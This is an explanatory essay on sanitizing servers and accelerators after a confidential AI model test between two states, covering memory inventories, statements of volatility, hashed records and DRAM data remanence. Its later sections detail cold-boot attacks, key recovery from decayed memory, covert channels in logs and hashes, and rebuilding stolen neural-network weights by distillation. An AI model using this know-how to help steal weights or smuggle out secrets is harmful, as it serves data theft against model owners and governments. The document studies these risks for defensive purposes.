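# Wiping, Keeping or Destroying the Hardware After a Confidential AI Test Between States

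## What a confidential test between states leaves behind

In a confidential test between states, one state examines another's AI model without getting a copy of it or showing the other state its questions. The model and the questions go into one set of machines, which runs the test and produces a short result for both governments to read. Afterwards, the machines' processors, memory and drives may still hold the model, the questions or both, so somebody has to take custody of the machines.

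The idea of a confidential test comes from arms control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that rival states may refuse to limit their AI work unless they can check on each other. They imagine a rule requiring developers to test how much powerful models widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. A state could prove its compliance by giving foreign inspectors access to the model itself, but that would give away what it most wants to protect. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, cites CIVET, a system that analyzes detector readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result.

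A confidential AI test between states involves up to three parties. The weights owner is the state whose model is being tested. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The test owner is the state that brings the test items, which are the secret questions, tasks and grading rules. The host runs the site and may be the weights owner, the test owner or a third country.

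### How the test runs

Suppose the site has four servers, each with eight accelerators, which are processor boards built for AI that have their own fast memory. The model has one trillion weights at 8 bits each, or 1 terabyte (TB). If it is spread evenly over the 32 accelerators, each holds about 31 gigabytes. The test has 2,000 items of 4 kilobytes each, or 8 megabytes (MB) in all. Both sides encrypt their material with 256-bit keys, which are only 32 bytes long.

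The proposals differ in detail, but a test would go roughly like this:

1. The two states agree on the program that will run the test and on the form of the result. Baker and colleagues point out that the weights owner can insist on a very small output, perhaps a bare "pass" or "fail", so that the test owner has little room to draw the model out through its questions.
2. They secure the site. In what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the test owner supplies, guards and operates the machines. The weights owner controls the room around them. It checks what the operators' screens show, blocks radio signals (possibly with a large metal cage), and makes sure that nobody walks out with a storage device.
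3. The weights owner loads the encrypted model, and the machines compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would compare this hash with the hash of the model in actual use, which catches a state that brings a weaker model to the test.
4. The test owner loads the encrypted test items.
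5. The approved program decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and grades the answers. From this point on the machines contain readable copies of everything.
6. The result leaves through a channel that both sides can watch. In the 2026 working draft, at least three separately built clusters (one that each side trusts, and one that a third party trusts) have to agree before anything goes out, and a splitter on the optical fiber gives both states the same signal.

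Scher and Thiergart doubt that a fixed list of questions is enough for a real test, since evaluators may need to retrain the model slightly or examine its internal workings to find out what it can do. Retraining would produce a second, altered terabyte of weights, which neither side had at the start and which would still contain nearly all of the first side's secret.

### The secrets and who must not have them

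| Secret | Size in the example | Who must not learn it | What a leak would give them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 TB | The test owner, and any third-country host | A working copy of the model |
| Test items | 8 MB | The weights owner, and any third-country host | A chance to prepare the next model for the questions |
| Transcripts (questions with the model's answers) | More than 8 MB | The weights owner, the test owner, and any third-country host | The questions for one side, the model's detailed abilities for the other |
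| Encryption keys | 32 bytes each | Everyone except the key's owner | Whatever the key unlocks |

The transcripts are especially awkward to handle. They mix one state's questions with the other's answers, so neither state is allowed to keep them, and neither will want to leave the deletion to the other.

Whether a machine counts as empty depends heavily on the sizes in the table. If 10 MB of readable data survives, that is one hundred-thousandth of the model. Nobody can run a model from it, although a fragment might reveal something about how its owner built it. The same 10 MB could hold every question in the test. An even smaller residue can expose the whole model if it contains the key, since a rival who has kept the encrypted model file, perhaps on one of the drives, needs only those 32 bytes to decrypt the full terabyte. An amount of residue that might matter little to the weights owner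 could therefore be a total loss for the test owner, and a percentage of "memory wiped" means little until someone specifies which secret might be in the rest.

Many accelerators also contain a private key, which the manufacturer installs so that the device can sign reports about its hardware and software, a process called attestation. This key is not part of either secret. But Scher and Thiergart warn, in discussing tracking chips, that someone who extracts such a key can forge the chip's reports about its location. A stolen key could also be used to forge reports about what a machine ran or erased.

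### What memory keeps

Volatile memory loses its contents without power, and non-volatile memory keeps them. During the test, the weights sit mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator's processor. HBM is a form of DRAM, a volatile memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge and must refresh it many times a second. The servers' ordinary working memory is also DRAM. Their drives are non-volatile, as are the small chips that hold firmware, the software a device needs to start.

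Cutting the power wipes the larger secret to a degree, because the charge in the memory chips drains away by itself. But it drains gradually, and more slowly in the cold, so attackers sometimes chill memory chips and read them soon after power-off (a cold-boot attack). On a drive, cutting the power erases nothing, and ordinary deletion often removes only the entry that tells the computer where the file was. Engineers use the term "data remanence" for data that stays readable after deletion or power-off.

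HBM shares a package with the processor. Baker and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to monitoring, because an inspector can hardly put a tap between the two. It also means the two states cannot remove the memory and share the rest of the hardware. An accelerator and its HBM have to be kept by the same custodian or destroyed together.

### One custodian, a laboratory and years of time

While the test is running, each state has people on the site, and an attack has to work without anyone noticing. The 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, builds its whole defense on this. It takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the figure of the covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, such a party holds back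 as long as

*p* × *C* > *G*.

The rival's guards, cameras and cross-checks keep *p* high, and a cheat who slips once has lost.

If one state takes the machines to its own laboratory after the test, *G* stays the same but *p* drops to nearly zero, so even a very large penalty *C* deters nobody. The custodian also no longer has to succeed at the first attempt, because it can buy accelerators of the same type and ruin as many as it likes while practicing. The draft acknowledges that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas, but it relies on live defenses to make up for that. Those defenses end with the test, so the secrets' only protection is the condition the machines were in when they left the room.

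How long the danger lasts depends on the type of memory. DRAM holds data only briefly after the power is cut, so the risk depends on who is near the machines in the first minutes and whether the power really went off. Data on drives or in firmware chips can remain readable for years, and a recovery method invented in 2031 will work on a drive that has been in a vault since 2026. Some of the secrets will have lost value by then, because newer models will overtake the old one and the test owner can write new questions. It seems unwise to count on this for questions about weapons, which may also reveal what the test owner knows about weapons.

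Some evidence suggests that security hardware holds up poorly once an attacker has sole possession of it. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a chip or chip region that protects keys) they had obtained. Baker and colleagues also cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Scher and Thiergart add that NVIDIA did not design the protected computing mode of its accelerators to withstand advanced physical attacks, the kind a custodian would try. These cases bear on the security of the keys and on whether to trust a device's own report that its memory is empty, but none involves recovering old data from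 a wiped machine.

### Clear, purge and destroy

Sanitization means making the data on a device infeasible to recover for a stated level of effort. The usual reference is a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition is by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*; it replaced an edition from 2014. NIST distinguishes three levels:

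- **Clear** protects against simple recovery, such as reading the device through its normal connections with ordinary software.
- **Purge** protects against recovery in a laboratory and leaves the device usable.
- **Destroy** protects against recovery in a laboratory and leaves the device unusable.

Two rival states, unlike a company selling off old laptops, can assume that someone would take the trouble to examine their drives in a laboratory. NIST's phrase "laboratory techniques" suggests an attacker with specialist staff, expensive instruments and patience, most obviously a state. Baker and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry already strips chips layer by layer and scans each layer with an electron microscope to find faults or settle lawsuits over stolen designs. They want inspectors to use the method to look for hidden circuits, but a custodian could use the same equipment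 to try to recover secrets. Clear is therefore inadequate for anything that has held weights, test items or keys.

Another reason the levels fit the test less well is that they suit an organization that wipes its own equipment and has only itself to satisfy. Here two owners have secrets in the same chip, so whoever wipes it has to remove the data and also convince a suspicious rival that no copy was kept.

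### What the proposals cover

The published proposals describe confidential tests between rival states as something for the future, and none of those discussed here gives an example of one. The nearest case that Baker and colleagues cite is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and with OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. Only one government took part. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still listed joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) under controlled conditions as a suggestion, and privacy-preserving audits as something to explore. Two governments could have run such a test without disclosing it.

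Scher and Thiergart give the clearest account of what the test itself requires: the right model, protection for both sides' secrets, and questions that measure what they should. They see two main technical ways to protect the secrets. One is the trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that runs only approved code, which they estimated in November 2024 would take one to four years. The other is a mutually trusted data center, which they estimated would take one to six. Its security might come from better chips, strict limits on the information that leaves, and resident staff with little outside contact. They think low-tech versions could come sooner with enough political will. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had not grown more confident about the hardware by March 2026, and its *Summary* of the work repeats that existing chips may not be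 secure against well-resourced states.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also call for a mutually verified data center for private computations, together with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centers. They judge that states cannot verify rules about data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. With a permanent center, states could put off deciding who takes the machines home, but they would face the question of wiping more often, because one state's model might be loaded onto accelerators that had held its rival's the week before.

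Much less has been written about what should happen to the hardware afterwards. The mutually trusted data center that Scher and Thiergart describe has rules for chips, staff and outgoing data, but no step for wiping the machines. Baker and colleagues would track samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction at the end of their working lives, but the purpose is to find secret data centers, and the scheme does not cover the data stored on the hardware. They mention wiping only when they write that an AI inspector has an advantage over a human one because its memory can be cleared of secrets afterwards, which is true only if someone can clear the hardware it ran on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the traffic between a data center and the outside world, but this would not capture data carried out on a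 physical drive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run its own verification effort. It obliges the treaty's agency to take every precaution with confidential information that comes to its knowledge. That duty would presumably cover a retired server holding such information, but it does not specify what to do with the server.

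The 2026 working draft goes furthest. It includes a method for wiping memory by filling it with random data and then querying the machine about that data. It also says that a full design has to cover "how to secure each step of the lifecycle", but leaves the details to a later version. That omission is odd, because the draft warns that even a few bits escaping from the evaluation room could do harm, and in its worked example the accelerators hold eight trillion bits of weights when the test stops.

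Without a rule for what happens to the hardware after the test, custody falls to whoever owns the machines or the building, so which state's secrets are at risk depends on the design. In the trusted cluster of Baker and colleagues, the test owner supplied the servers, so it would take them away with whatever is left of the other state's model inside. The working draft puts the evaluation room in the weights owner's data center, so the test owner would have to leave and might leave its test questions behind.

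## Before wiping: listing every memory and saving the record

The two states first have to agree on what there is to wipe, regardless of who takes the machines home. The best time to make the list is before either side loads anything, because engineers from both sides can then open a server, photograph its boards and look up part numbers without risking exposure to secrets. They could buy five servers instead of four and take apart one chosen at random. Starting early also helps because, as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out, the choice of hardware affects how hard the cleaning will be, and a part with no effective erase command may have to be destroyed. Their guidelines assume that an organization knows where its sensitive information is, and they write that an organization that doesn't know will probably lose control of some of it.

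### What goes on the list

The large memories are easy to find. NVIDIA's parts list for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 accelerators, includes 640 GB of accelerator memory (80 GB of HBM per accelerator), two ordinary processors, switches that link the accelerators, and two 1.92 TB system drives that mirror each other, so every file on them is stored twice. The parties would add to this list the server's working memory, the network cards, and the caches inside the processors, which hold tens of megabytes of data the chip is working on.

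A part that looks like a single item can also contain several memories. TechInsights, a firm that dismantles electronics, took apart a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators. According to Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2025), the circuit board of one of its solid-state drives had five kinds of memory: the main flash, a DRAM chip, a second type of flash and two small chips for settings and identification.

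The accelerator's components are harder to list. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how the H100 works in its protected mode, and describes three small control processors, a settings chip attached to the accelerator, and fuses that hold its identity key. The HBM's contents are unencrypted while the accelerator runs, and may include encryption keys and data left from an earlier job. NVIDIA publishes so little that the researchers could not determine which of two control processors writes the attestation report, because the company's patents indicate one and a presentation indicates the other. Two governments could demand better documents, but they would still rely on the manufacturer for much of this part of the list.

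The list should also include equipment around the servers that has memory, such as operators' consoles, cameras, network recorders and the devices each side brings to watch the other. A recording of an operator's screen, for example, may show test items. Parts that fail during the test need to stay on the list too. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) lets customers keep defective parts they would otherwise have to return, because sensitive data may remain in them. Similarly, a drive that fails during a test between states should stay in the room.

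The parties could model the list on NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which has a line for each layer of a system and names who must supply the evidence for it. A shared list would need two names per line, one from each state. It should also record any memory that is already out of service. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty HBM channel by setting fuses in the chip. This changes the measurements in the attestation report and makes the check fail under some older drivers, which an inspector who did not know about the repair might mistake for tampering.

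### Statements of volatility

For the small chips, the usual starting point is a statement of volatility, the manufacturer's list of the memories in a product and whether each keeps data without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, an accelerator server, dates from 2021 and has nearly 40 non-volatile entries against seven volatile ones. For each memory Dell gives the size, the position on the board, the purpose, whether ordinary software can write to it, how data gets in and what protects it from being overwritten. A few of the entries:

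| Memory | Size | Normal contents | Write protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up (BIOS) flash | 32 MB | Boot code | Software |
| Management controller's flash | 8 GB | Firmware, diagnostics, drivers | The controller's own firmware |
| Backup flash on the drive controller | 8 GB | Cached data after a power loss | None |
| Front control panel's flash | 4 MB | Service tag, copy of the event log | The controller's own firmware, as needed |
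| Drive backplane's identification chip | 256 bytes | Part information | None |
| Status-light microcontroller | 8 KB | Code that drives the light | Hardware wiring |

The management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard that operators use to start, monitor and repair the server remotely. Its 8 GB of memory is easy to overlook because people don't usually think of the controller as storage.

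Dell's statement leaves out parts that the customer chooses, including the accelerators and the main drives, which in this case hold most of the secrets. It also seems to swap the types of two memories on one logic chip, listing the RAM as flash and the flash as RAM. That hardly matters to a company retiring an old server, but a suspicious rival would want to know which type each memory is.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend statements of volatility but warn that "vendors may state volatility details differently", as a few examples show. Dell classes the processor as volatile, but Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (2023) for one server, issued in August, classes it as non-volatile and lists removing mains power and the battery for five minutes as the way to clear it. The same document marks the BIOS flash as free of user data, although Supermicro's March statement for another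 group of servers marks it as containing some. A third, undated Supermicro statement has only "NO" in the volatility column for several flash chips. None of the three Supermicro statements gives memory sizes.

Some of this is only a matter of definition. A settings memory that runs on a small battery is volatile if the battery counts as power and non-volatile if it doesn't. The parties would do better to write their own questions (does it keep data with the mains off or the battery out, and what can write to it?) and check the answers on the server they took apart.

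Some statements are available only on request. In *Letter of Vloatility* [sic], a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asking about two network cards is told to open a support case or go through a sales representative. The instructions for clearing memory can be very short. NVIDIA's certificate of volatility for Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, lists "Power off" as the steps to clear its 128 GB of working memory.

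### How secrets end up in odd places

A server can copy secrets to its drives without anyone intending it. If the grading program fails on a test item, it may write the item's text into an error log so that a programmer can see what went wrong. If the operating system crashes, it may save a copy of what was in memory, called a crash dump. When working memory runs short, the system temporarily moves some of its contents to a part of the drive called swap space, and those contents could include a key. The program has already decrypted the files by this point, so the copies on the drive are readable.

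Drives also make their own copies of data. When a block of storage starts to fail, the drive moves the data to a spare block and stops using the old one, which may still hold the data even though ordinary commands can't reach it. Drives also have more storage than the user can address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address 900 GB. The remaining 124 GB could hold 15,500 copies of the test items.

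The drive controller in Dell's server has a 4 GB cache for data moving to and from the disks. If the power fails, the controller copies that cache into its 8 GB backup flash. Pulling the plug to empty volatile memory could therefore copy a secret into memory that keeps its contents without power, and Dell notes that the server's main processor cannot access that flash. An orderly shutdown should avoid the copy. If the owners encrypted their files beforehand, the cache should mostly contain encrypted data, though a crash dump would pass through it unencrypted on its way to the disk.

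In the same server, a chip behind the front control panel also keeps a copy of the system's event log, so wiping the management controller would leave that copy in place. Event logs normally record faults and temperatures rather than test questions, but somebody would have to check this one.

### Which parts can hold which secret

A memory cannot leak more data than it can hold, so comparing its capacity with the size of each secret shows which secrets it matters for. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* describes a server motherboard with two 64 MB chips, one for the BIOS and one for the management controller. NVIDIA lists the H100 card's firmware chip at 8 megabits, or 1 MB. The table compares these and some of the memories above with the secrets in the example.

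| Memory | Size | 256-bit keys | Copies of the test items | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backplane identification chip | 256 bytes | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| H100 card's firmware chip | 1 MB | 31,000 | 1/8 | 0.0001% |
| Motherboard firmware chip | 64 MB | 2 million | 8 | 0.0064% |
| Management controller's flash | 8 GB | 250 million | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| HBM of one H100 | 80 GB | 2.5 billion | 10,000 | 8% |
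| System drive | 1.92 TB | 60 billion | 240,000 | 100% |

Holding the weights would take about 15,600 of the 64 MB chips. Even the 8 GB memories, two in each of four servers like Dell's, total only 64 GB. Storing each weight less precisely might shrink the model to a quarter of its size, but 250 GB still would not fit. The parts that could hold the full weights are therefore HBM, server memory, drives and any recorder with a large disk. Smaller memories matter too if evaluators retrain the model by adding a small set of extra weights. These might total 1 GB, which fits easily in the management controller's flash. They are of little use without the model, but the weights owner has it and could learn from them what its rival was looking for.

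The test items fit in far more places because they need only 8 MB, or perhaps 3 MB once the text is compressed. Those places include the BIOS flash, the larger caches and the 4 MB chip behind the control panel. A key fits in almost every memory on Dell's list, including the 256-byte chip that identifies the drive backplane and has no write protection. It seems unlikely that a key would end up there by accident. The possibility that someone put it there on purpose is part of the problem of convincing a rival that a memory is empty.

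Because one leaked key unlocks any encrypted copy of the weights, the inventory needs a second list, covering every copy of the keys and the encrypted files, on or off the site. That includes any recording of the encrypted upload that the test owner's monitoring equipment has properly made. Chandramouli and Hibbard also say that destroying a key works only if every copy is destroyed, including backups. The owners can make this easier by encrypting the files for the test with a new key that they use for nothing else.

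### Making the list shorter

The most useful step is probably to run the servers without drives, because leaving a memory out is easier than proving it empty. The servers can load their software over a cable from one storage machine, which leaves one set of drives instead of four. The operators then have to turn off swap space and crash dumps, which the servers may otherwise send to the storage machine.

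Removing optional controllers also helps. Leaving out the drive controller removes eight entries from Dell's list, including the 8 GB backup flash. The management controller is harder to leave out because many servers need it to start, but newer designs put it on a separate card. In one of the Supermicro statements, the BIOS flash and both of the management controller's flash chips are on the same plug-in module. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780*, a current eight-accelerator server, has a similar module, with the security chip that stores keys also soldered to it. After the test, the parties could remove this card from each server and deal with it separately.

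Write protection would take a firmware chip off the list of places where a secret could be stored, but only if the protection is physical. In Dell's older statement, software or firmware protects the larger chips, and anyone who controls that code can presumably turn the protection off. The only entry Dell describes as protected by hardware wiring is the 8 KB microcontroller for the status light. The parties could ask the manufacturer for a switch or jumper that cuts the write line, which both sides could inspect.

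With newer accelerators, the test could use fewer machines. The XE9780 takes eight accelerators with 270 GB of memory each, 2.16 TB in total, so one server could hold the entire model and its working data. The test would run more slowly, but the inventory would no longer include the other three servers or the network between them. The drawback is that any four of those accelerators could hold the complete model, whereas each accelerator in the example holds only a thirty-second of it.

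### What to save before wiping

Wiping destroys evidence as well as secrets. A year later, the test owner may suspect that its rival brought a weaker model, or the weights owner may complain that half the questions had nothing to do with weapons. If the machines are empty by then, the two governments have only what they saved. At a minimum they would want:

- the result, signed by both sides
- hashes of the weights, the test items, the test program and the transcripts
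- the inventory, with serial numbers and with hashes of the firmware before and after the test
- a log of who entered, when the power went off and which parts were replaced

Saving the hashes lets the parties erase a secret and still settle disputes about it later. Each owner keeps its original file at home. In a dispute, the owner brings the file to a secure facility, which computes the hash again and compares it with the saved one. Nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses this arrangement for whole data centers. The auditor receives only hashes, and the operator has to store the data behind them and produce it when challenged.

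The auditor need not check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor opens *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In the paper's example, 3,200 challenges catch a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% probability. The same formula would help with a dispute about the test questions. If the test owner saved a separate hash for each of its 2,000 items and 5% of the items were improper, opening 50 at random would expose at least one improper item more than 90% of the time, while the other 1,950 stayed secret.

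Transcripts are harder, because neither side may keep them, and a hash is useless without the text behind it. The facility could run the test again from the saved inputs, but according to the same paper, exact replay of AI computations is difficult, and a single changed word gives a different hash. Another option is to keep the transcripts encrypted and split the key between the states. One state gets a random string, the other gets that string combined bit by bit with the key, and neither half reveals anything without the other. But the state with more to fear from the transcripts can destroy its half. The agreement could require a state that cannot produce its half to lose the dispute, though a government might accept that if revealing the transcripts would be worse.

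Domestic law may also restrict wiping. Chandramouli and Hibbard tell US agencies to consult their records officers before wiping anything, because agencies may destroy federal records only under a procedure set by statute. If the United States is the test owner, its lawyers would have to decide in advance whether the transcripts count as federal records.

### Checking that the record carries no secrets

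The saved record leaves the room, so someone could use it to smuggle data out. A key needs only 32 bytes (256 bits), which fits easily in an innocent-looking record. Pass or fail marks for 2,000 items take up 2,000 bits, enough for seven keys. If a log has 2,000 lines and each gives the time to the microsecond, the last six digits could carry about 20 bits per line, or about 155 keys in all. The total score, a number from 0 to 2,000, takes only 11 bits.

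The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on the exact form of every field in the record, leaving as little free choice as possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists precise timestamps, temperatures, fan speeds and random numbers as data that an auditor cannot verify and that rules should limit. In its design, both parties can work out the timestamps for themselves when the hashes arrive, and they jointly produce any random numbers the protocol needs. In the usual version of this "coin flip", each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can steer the outcome, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

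Hashes should be treated with the same suspicion, because a 256-bit hash is as long as a 256-bit key. A rigged machine could print the key to the weights in place of the transcript hash, and nobody could tell by looking. Each hash should therefore be computed more than once. The weights owner can recompute the hash of its own file at home, the test owner can do the same for its items, and both can recompute the program's hash. Only the transcript hash can't be checked outside the room, so it should leave only if separately built clusters compute the same value. The fingerprinting design, like the 2026 working draft, splits the outgoing signal so that both sides see it.

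Even a correctly computed hash can reveal the original text if that text is easy to guess. The weights owner could hash thousands of likely questions and look for matches. The test owner prevents this by adding a long random string to each item before hashing it and keeping the string with the original. Each government can add its signature outside the room, on a computer that has never held either secret.

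After both sides have confirmed that they can read their copies, there should be a short period before wiping begins in which either side may object, for example because the hash of a firmware chip has changed since the morning of the test. That chip may be the best evidence of tampering, but it may also contain a key. The agreement has to set a time limit for settling objections, or a state could prevent the wiping by raising one after another.

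## Emptying memory that needs power

When the time for objections runs out, the servers are still on. The accelerators' HBM contains readable weights, and the servers' working memory contains test items, transcripts and probably keys. It makes sense to start wiping with this memory because it holds the biggest secret and is the easiest to empty. HBM and working memory are both kinds of DRAM. The processors' caches are SRAM (static RAM), which stores each bit in a small loop of transistors and also needs power to keep it. The two sides have to agree on how long to wait after the power goes off, and on what could make the data last longer than they expect.

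### Why data outlasts the power

A DRAM cell is a tiny capacitor behind a transistor that works as a gate. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0, or the other way round in some cells. To read a row of cells, the chip opens the gates, lets the charge spread onto wires at half voltage, and amplifies the slight rise or fall into a clear 1 or 0. This also tops up the capacitors, whose charge leaks away between reads. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (Hassan, 2023) gives the usual refresh period as 32 or 64 milliseconds for DDR4, a common type of server memory, and 16 or 32 milliseconds for its successor, DDR5.

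Most memory cells keep their values for far longer than a tenth of a second after the power fails. The refresh period is short because it has to suit the weakest of billions of cells in a hot machine. At one refresh every 64 milliseconds, a cell misses more than 150 refreshes in ten seconds without power, and it may still hold its value.

Charge leaks faster in a hot chip. The DDR5 standard, for example, requires refreshes twice as often once a chip is above 85 °C. As a rough rule, suppose that the time a memory takes to go blank doubles with every 10 °C of cooling. If it takes *t*₂₀ at 20 °C, then at a temperature *T* it takes

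*t*(*T*) = *t*₂₀ × 2^((20 − *T*)/10).

Memory that holds data for 10 seconds without power at room temperature would hold it for about 21 minutes at −50 °C. Real chips vary a lot, so this figure is useful only for estimating safety margins. Hassan also describes cells that switch unpredictably between long and short retention, so a single test of a chip can't establish how long each cell will hold its data.

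A memory cell that has lost its charge settles into its ground state, which is 0 or 1 depending on how the chip's designers wired it. If the original data had as many ones as zeros, about half the bits in a blank memory will match it by chance. In the percentages below, a copy with 50% of its bits correct is therefore worthless.

### The cold-boot experiments

DRAM has been known since the 1970s to hold data for a time without being refreshed. In 1978 a chip in liquid nitrogen kept all its data for a week without a refresh. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) cites that result and seems to be the first thorough study of its security implications. The researchers filled the memory of six computers, built between 1999 and 2007, with a random-looking pattern, left it unrefreshed for different lengths of time, and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperatures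 (about 25 to 44 °C), the machine that lost data fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. The loss followed an S-shaped curve, with few errors at first and then a rapid increase.

Cooling the chips slowed the decay. When they were chilled to about −50 °C with ordinary duster spray, typically fewer than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, only 0.17% of one module's bits were wrong.

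Halderman and colleagues also found that the decay was predictable. At a given temperature, each cell failed after a consistent time, and the cells failed in much the same order at other temperatures. An attacker who still has the module, as a custodian would for years, can therefore repeat the experiment on it to learn which cells fail first, and then trust those bits less in the stolen copy.

The team mainly wanted encryption keys, and it used its copies of the memory to break several widely used disk-encryption products. An attacker can often recover a key even after some of its bits have decayed, because programs often store values calculated from the key next to it, and these can be used to correct the errors. Halderman and colleagues could rebuild nearly any 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher, within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed. Later researchers extended the approach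 to other kinds of key. Banegas and Villanueva-Polanco (2022), in *On recovering block cipher secret keys in the cold boot attack setting*, calculate that their method could tolerate up to 40% noise for some versions of a signature scheme called Picnic, though part of it would need a quantum computer.

Processor makers have since added scrambling, which mixes the data with a changing pattern on its way to memory, but researchers have still carried out cold-boot attacks on scrambled DDR3 and DDR4 memory. In 2017, Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues examined the scramblers in modern processors for this weakness in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*. Encryption with a key that stays inside the processor is much stronger than scrambling, and the confidential-computing modes of recent server processors provide it.

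3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) has the most useful measurements for current memory. The firmware company tested DDR4 and DDR5 modules at room temperature and concluded that, for most of them, an attacker was unlikely to recover anything useful after ten seconds without power. One module needed two minutes. The tests showed no practical difference between DDR4 and DDR5, or between an orderly shutdown and pulling the plug. The two-minute module gives some support to a warning from Halderman and colleagues. They had seen newer memory decay faster than older memory, but cautioned that this might not continue because manufacturers also want longer retention to save power.

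But servers mostly use error-correcting (ECC) memory, and 3mdeb could not get usable results for it. When such a server starts, its firmware writes a fixed pattern over the whole memory, because reading uninitialized ECC memory would cause errors. This protects the data if someone restarts the same server, but not if they move the memory module to a machine that skips the wipe. Halderman and colleagues point out that the error correction might even help the thief.

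### Recovering a neural network from cold memory

Keys were the natural target in 2008, when few computers contained a model worth stealing. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) recovered a neural network this way, the first time anyone had done so as far as they knew. They attacked a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, that was running image classifiers with an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small plug-in accelerator. The owner could encrypt the model file, but the Pi had to decrypt it before passing it to the accelerator. The researchers chilled the Pi's memory, restarted the machine with their own software and copied the data that remained. They estimated that the equipment cost less than $10.

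The paper calls the Pi's memory SRAM, apparently by mistake. A Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM, as was the memory in the Halderman study that Won and colleagues cite for the effect, so the result belongs with the other DRAM experiments.

The table gives the share of memory recovered at three temperatures. The last two columns are estimates of what those shares would mean for the secrets in a confidential test, assuming errors fall evenly on all bits. One byte is one character of a test item or one 8-bit weight.

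| Chip temperature | Memory recovered | Wrong bits in a 256-bit key | Bytes with at least one wrong bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 °C | 99.96% | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| −20 °C | 99% | 2.6 | 8% |
| −10 °C | 62% | 97 | 98% |

At −20 °C a test question would look as if it had typos, but anyone could still read it. An attacker could fix two or three wrong bits in a 256-bit key by trying every combination, since there are only about 2.8 million ways to choose three bits. At −10 °C the text would be lost, and 62% is not far above the 50% that blank memory would match by chance. In this setup, a difference of 20 degrees was enough to go from an almost perfect copy to almost nothing.

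Won and colleagues ran the recovery 100 times for each of six small classifiers and rebuilt the architecture every time. At the lowest error rate, the stolen copies lost at most 0.5% of the original's accuracy. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote barely improved the copy, because the same bits tended to go wrong each time. The paper also gives a per-bit error rate of about three in a million, far below the 0.04% in its other figures, and does not explain the difference.

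Networks tolerate errors in their weights partly because they add up the effects of many weights, so a small error in one usually makes little difference to the sum. The number format also helps. These networks used 32 bits per weight: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and 23 for the finer digits. An error in the finer digits changes the weight only slightly, but an error in the exponent can turn 0.3 into an enormous number and ruin the output. Errors that large are easy to spot because nearly all the weights in such networks lie between −5 and 5. Won and colleagues halved any weight outside this range until it fell within it.

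With the higher error rates of the earlier studies (1% of ones turning into zeros and 0.1% of zeros into ones), this simple correction was not enough, and the copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy. The researchers repaired them with distillation, training each damaged copy to imitate the original network's answers. On one standard set of images, training with a few thousand pictures cut the loss to between 3% and 14%, depending on the network and the pictures (the paper's summary reports under 10%, but some of its results are higher). Similar pictures also worked, so the researchers did not need the original training data. Starting from the damaged weights was much better than starting from scratch. For three of the networks, distillation with a tenth of the original data left a loss of 4 to 7%, while training the same architecture from scratch with that data left about 35%.

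Distillation, however, requires answers from the original model. Won and colleagues could put the victim's device back into service and keep querying it, but after a confidential test, the test owner no longer has access to the rival's model. If the developer sells access to the same model, the test owner could query it that way. For a model that stays secret, the test owner would have at most the transcripts, which the parties are also about to wipe.

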